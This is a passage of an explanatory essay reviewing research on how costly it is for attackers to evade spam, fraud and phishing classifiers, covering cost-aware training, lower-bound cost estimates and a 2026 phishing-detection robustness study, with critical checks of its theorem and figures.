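Chen and colleagues used cost categories instead of prices when they trained their decision trees to detect spam links on Twitter. For each of 25 features, they rated the spammer's cost of raising it and of lowering it as negligible, low, medium or high. They considered what the spammer would have to buy, whether the change would break the attack or make it conspicuous, whether raising or lowering the feature was harder, and what kind of example the spammer started from.

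For example, spammers often host many malicious pages on the same few "bulletproof" servers, whose operators tolerate criminal content. Spreading the pages over more servers would look less suspicious but would require renting more, so Chen and colleagues ranked the cost of that change as high. They ranked the cost of sending more tweets as medium, since an account that tweets far more than others is easy to spot.

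An algorithm still needs numeric costs, so they converted the ranks to numbers in four ways. In one conversion, a unit of change costs 1, 2 or 4 for the lower three ranks, and changes in the highest rank are not allowed. In another, the costs for the four ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 3. The choice of conversion made little difference to the results. Under all four conversions, one of their classifiers, trained with the second, was about 8 to 10 times as costly to evade as an ordinary classifier.

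In the same results, trees trained without cost estimates, against a plain L_∞ bound of 0.05, had a higher evasion cost than all 19 cost-aware versions under every conversion Chen and colleagues used. Cost-aware training had beaten plain L_∞ training on both accuracy and robustness only when the plain bound was smaller, at 0.03. But the trees with the 0.05 bound were 94.5% accurate and raised false alarms on 7.3% of harmless links, while the cost-aware classifier in the previous paragraph was 97.8% accurate and raised false alarms on 2.7%. The expert ranks helped mainly by showing which features the classifier could safely keep using.

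### Is a lower bound enough?

Kireev and colleagues answer the main objection by arguing that a defender doesn't need exact costs, only a lower bound on them. Write c_low for the defender's assumed cost. If c_low(x, x′) ≤ c(x, x′) for every possible change, then

{x′ : c(x, x′) ≤ B} ⊆ {x′ : c_low(x, x′) ≤ B}

If a defender underestimates the attacker's costs, the disguises it prepares for include every one the attacker can afford. For example, a bank that assumes a card costs $15 when it really costs $20 is safe if its classifier withstands every disguise that would be affordable at $15.

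The logic is sound, but a safe lower bound can be too low to be useful. Zero is a lower bound on any cost, and a bank that assumed all changes were free would have to ignore every feature that an attacker could change. Less extreme underestimates cause a milder version of this problem. The attacker's limit is Σ w_i |d_i| ≤ B, so dividing every price by three has the same effect as tripling the budget. A bank that expected attackers to spend $10 but set every price at a third of its true value would in effect train for a budget of $30. At that budget, the card-fraud defence was so inaccurate that deleting the three features was better.

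It's also easy to make an estimate that is too high to be a lower bound. The price of 2.5 cents per like was meant to be realistic, but likes sold for less. The mistake matters little here, because a bot detector can drop the purchasable features with almost no loss of accuracy.

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), contains a deeper objection. They study people who adapt to a published rule, including people the rule should accept. Suppose that sound borrowers have credit scores of at least 55, unsound ones have at most 50, and anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points. A lender that knows this can require a score of 61, which every sound applicant can reach and no unsound applicant can. A cautious lender that assumes people can raise their scores by 20 points will require 71, and sound applicants who start between 55 and 60 can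 no longer qualify.

In their worst case, any error at all can be ruinous. For any two cost functions in the family they study that weight the features differently, they construct data on which a classifier that is perfect under one is wrong half the time under the other. That data is artificial, so they also work out a milder case, in which the two classes form equal, bell-shaped clouds. If m is the distance from the centre of each cloud to the midpoint between them, σ is the spread, and e is the error in estimating how far people can shift their scores, then wrong costs add

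Φ(m/σ) − ½ [ Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ) ]

to the error rate, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With m = 2σ and the correct costs, the classifier gets 2.3% of cases wrong. If e = σ, that rises to 8%, and if e = 2σ, to 25%. The formula gives the same result whether the guess was too high or too low, so an intentionally low estimate of costs offers no protection here.

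This objection is stronger for loans than for payments, because honest customers rarely alter a payment to get it past a fraud detector. If only attackers adapt, a low cost estimate still keeps them out but causes more false alarms. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suggest training for the worst case over a range of plausible costs, no wider than necessary, instead of relying on a single guess.

Using an L_p bound still involves guessing. As Kireev and colleagues point out, somebody has to choose the radius, and that choice also requires knowledge of the application. The researchers who attacked ballot classifiers needed six election security experts to set theirs. Even with their lower-bound argument, Kireev and colleagues name the need to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains as the main limitation of their work, and they call for research on what happens when the estimates are wrong.

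### Pricing a change by the time it takes

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (March 2026), Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues based costs on time. A phishing site imitates a real one to steal passwords. An earlier study that they cite found that the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours and that 95% ended within 72. Attackers can remove some signs of phishing in that time, but not others.

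Their data set describes 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites, using 30 features. Each feature has a value of −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate), and the phisher can only raise it. One unit of cost stands for a change the phisher can make within a day, and four units stand for a change that takes weeks.

| Features | Examples | −1 to 0 | −1 to +1 | 0 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
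| Surface | links on the page, security certificate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Intermediate | length of domain registration, listing on Google | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | age of domain, amount of traffic | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If a site has suspicious links and a neutral certificate, making both look legitimate costs 2 for the links and 1 for the certificate, for a total of 3. Under a stricter version of the list, infrastructure features can never reach +1.

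The units measure difficulty only loosely. Several weeks are far more than four times as long as a day, and a phisher whose site will be gone in three days can't make a change that takes weeks. The stricter list only partly reflects this, because the phisher can still make a young domain look neutral for 4 units.

Allagan and colleagues calculated each site's exact MAC with uniform-cost search, up to a budget of 18 units. They compared four kinds of classifier on 300 phishing sites that all four had detected. From the results they drew a survival curve,

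S(B) = share of detected sites with MAC > B

which is the success-rate curve from the first section turned upside down. They also measured how far the attacks concentrated on a few features. Their concentration index takes all the edits in the cheapest evasions and gives the share that fell on the three most frequently edited features. If the edits were spread evenly over 30 features, it would be 10%.

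The next table gives the results. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random phishing site as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. The last column comes from a separate test with eight features, most of them related to infrastructure, under the stricter price list.

| Classifier | AUC | Median MAC | Middle half of MACs | Edits on top three features | Impossible to evade (eight features) |
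|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.993 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% | 18% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.990 | 2 | 2 to 2 | 89% | 17% |
| XGBoost | 0.995 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% | 19% |

All four classifiers recognise unaltered sites very well, but a phisher can get a typical detected site past any of them with a day or two of surface changes. Allagan and colleagues report that, with the full feature set, only 22% to 28% of sites were still detected at a budget of 2, and 2% or 3% at a budget of 4. For the gradient-boosted trees, the three most edited features were the page's links, certificate and form handling.

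An attacker doesn't need exact search to do this. When Allagan and colleagues limited the attacker to a greedy search with 50 queries, survival at a budget of 2 rose by at most 8 percentage points.

### Is it the prices or the classifier?

From these results, Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on "feature economics rather than model complexity". They support this with a theorem about a cost floor. Let c_min be the price of the cheapest single change, and suppose that a share α of the detected sites can get through with one change at that price. Then

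share of sites with MAC ≤ c_min ≥ α

and if α is at least one half, the median MAC can't be higher than c_min. They infer that no classifier can do better unless the defender changes the features or the prices.

The proof is one step long, as they acknowledge. If a site can evade the classifier for 1 unit, its MAC is at most 1. The difficulty is in the assumption, because whether a single cheap change is enough depends on the classifier, even when the features and prices are the same. Take a site with a neutral certificate (0) and a suspiciously young domain (−1). One classifier adds the two values and passes any site that scores 0 or more, so upgrading the certificate gets the site through for 1 unit. Another uses only the domain's age and passes any site whose domain isn't suspiciously young, so the phisher has to spend 4 units.

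The theorem also doesn't explain the main result, a median of 2. With all 30 features, the cheapest change costs 1 unit, and only about 31% of sites could evade detection at that cost. The theorem applies to the median only if at least 50% can. Allagan and colleagues say that the next cost level holds the median down instead, which describes the result but doesn't follow from the theorem. The minimum cost did determine the median for a set of seven features taken only from the page's presentation, where 62% of sites could evade detection for 1 unit and the median was 1.

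The 31% figure probably varies by classifier. The lower quartile of evasion cost was 1 unit for logistic regression and 2 for the three tree-based classifiers, which suggests that a larger share of sites was at the floor for logistic regression.

The four classifiers had the same median cost, which is good evidence that switching from one ordinary classifier to another doesn't help much, but there are reasons not to generalize further. Costs are whole numbers, so quite different classifiers can easily share a median of 2. Three of the four are ensembles of decision trees, and two of those use gradient boosting. None was trained to resist evasion. Chen and colleagues used such training, along with more and deeper trees, and made spam links up to 10.6 times as costly to disguise without changing the features or prices.

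The test with eight features also contradicts the strong claim, because the choice of classifier determined whether some sites could evade detection at all. Under the stricter cost estimates, phishers could find no evasion for 17% to 19% of sites against a tree-based classifier, but they could always evade logistic regression.

That test does support the narrower point that one cheap, influential feature can undo the benefit of expensive ones. Under the ordinary price list, cutting the 30 features to eight lowered accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points and left the median MAC at 2. The eight features still included the certificate, which phishers can upgrade within a day, and nearly all the cheapest evasions began with it. Allagan and colleagues don't report results for the same set without the certificate, which would have been the natural next test.

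### How wrong can the prices be?

Allagan and colleagues repeated the search with different prices, mostly on the gradient-boosted trees. Halving or doubling the cost of intermediate or infrastructure changes left the median at 2, because phishers hardly ever needed those changes. Moving the certificate to the intermediate group made no difference to the median with all 30 features, but raised it from 2 to 3 with the eight. Multiplying the price of surface changes had a much larger effect:

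| Surface prices multiplied by | Median MAC | Edits on top three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 87% |
| 3 | 6 | 84% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% |

They present this as confirmation that the lowest-cost changes set the level of robustness. The last row points to another explanation, which is that phishers chose the top three features because the classifier relied on them so heavily. With surface costs multiplied by four, changing a link or a certificate costs as much as changing the age of a domain, and more than changing an intermediate feature. If phishers had chosen those three features for their low cost, they should have moved to others. Instead, the same three stayed on top and the median rose to 8.

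A better classifier may not easily avoid the problem, because the three features may be the best signs of phishing in this data. Any accurate classifier would then depend on them, and the limit would come from what information the data contains about a site as well as from the prices.

In a final test, Allagan and colleagues multiplied each price by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. Over 50 trials the median stayed at 2, and the concentration index hardly moved. Errors in real price data can be much larger than 20%, since verifying a fake account can cost 60 times as much in one country as in another. The results are reassuring about the broad ranking of cheap and expensive changes, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a defender has put a feature in the wrong group.

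The data set dates from 2015 and uses a fixed list of features that researchers designed by hand. It doesn't record how closely a page resembles a real brand's site, how its scripts behave, or what public logs contain about its certificate, all of which newer detectors can use. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements need repeating on current data. Their attacker also edits recorded features instead of real pages, so some of the lowest-cost evasions may be harder to build in practice than in the search. But the attacker can only remove suspicious signs, and a real phisher who could also add reassuring ones might evade detection at even lower cost.

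Some of the published figures are also inconsistent with each other. Allagan and colleagues score each classifier by the average height of its survival curve up to a budget of 18, and the gradient-boosted trees score 0.076. But the quartiles indicate that at least three-quarters of the sites cost 2 or more to disguise. If the rest cost at least 1, the score should be at least about 0.097.
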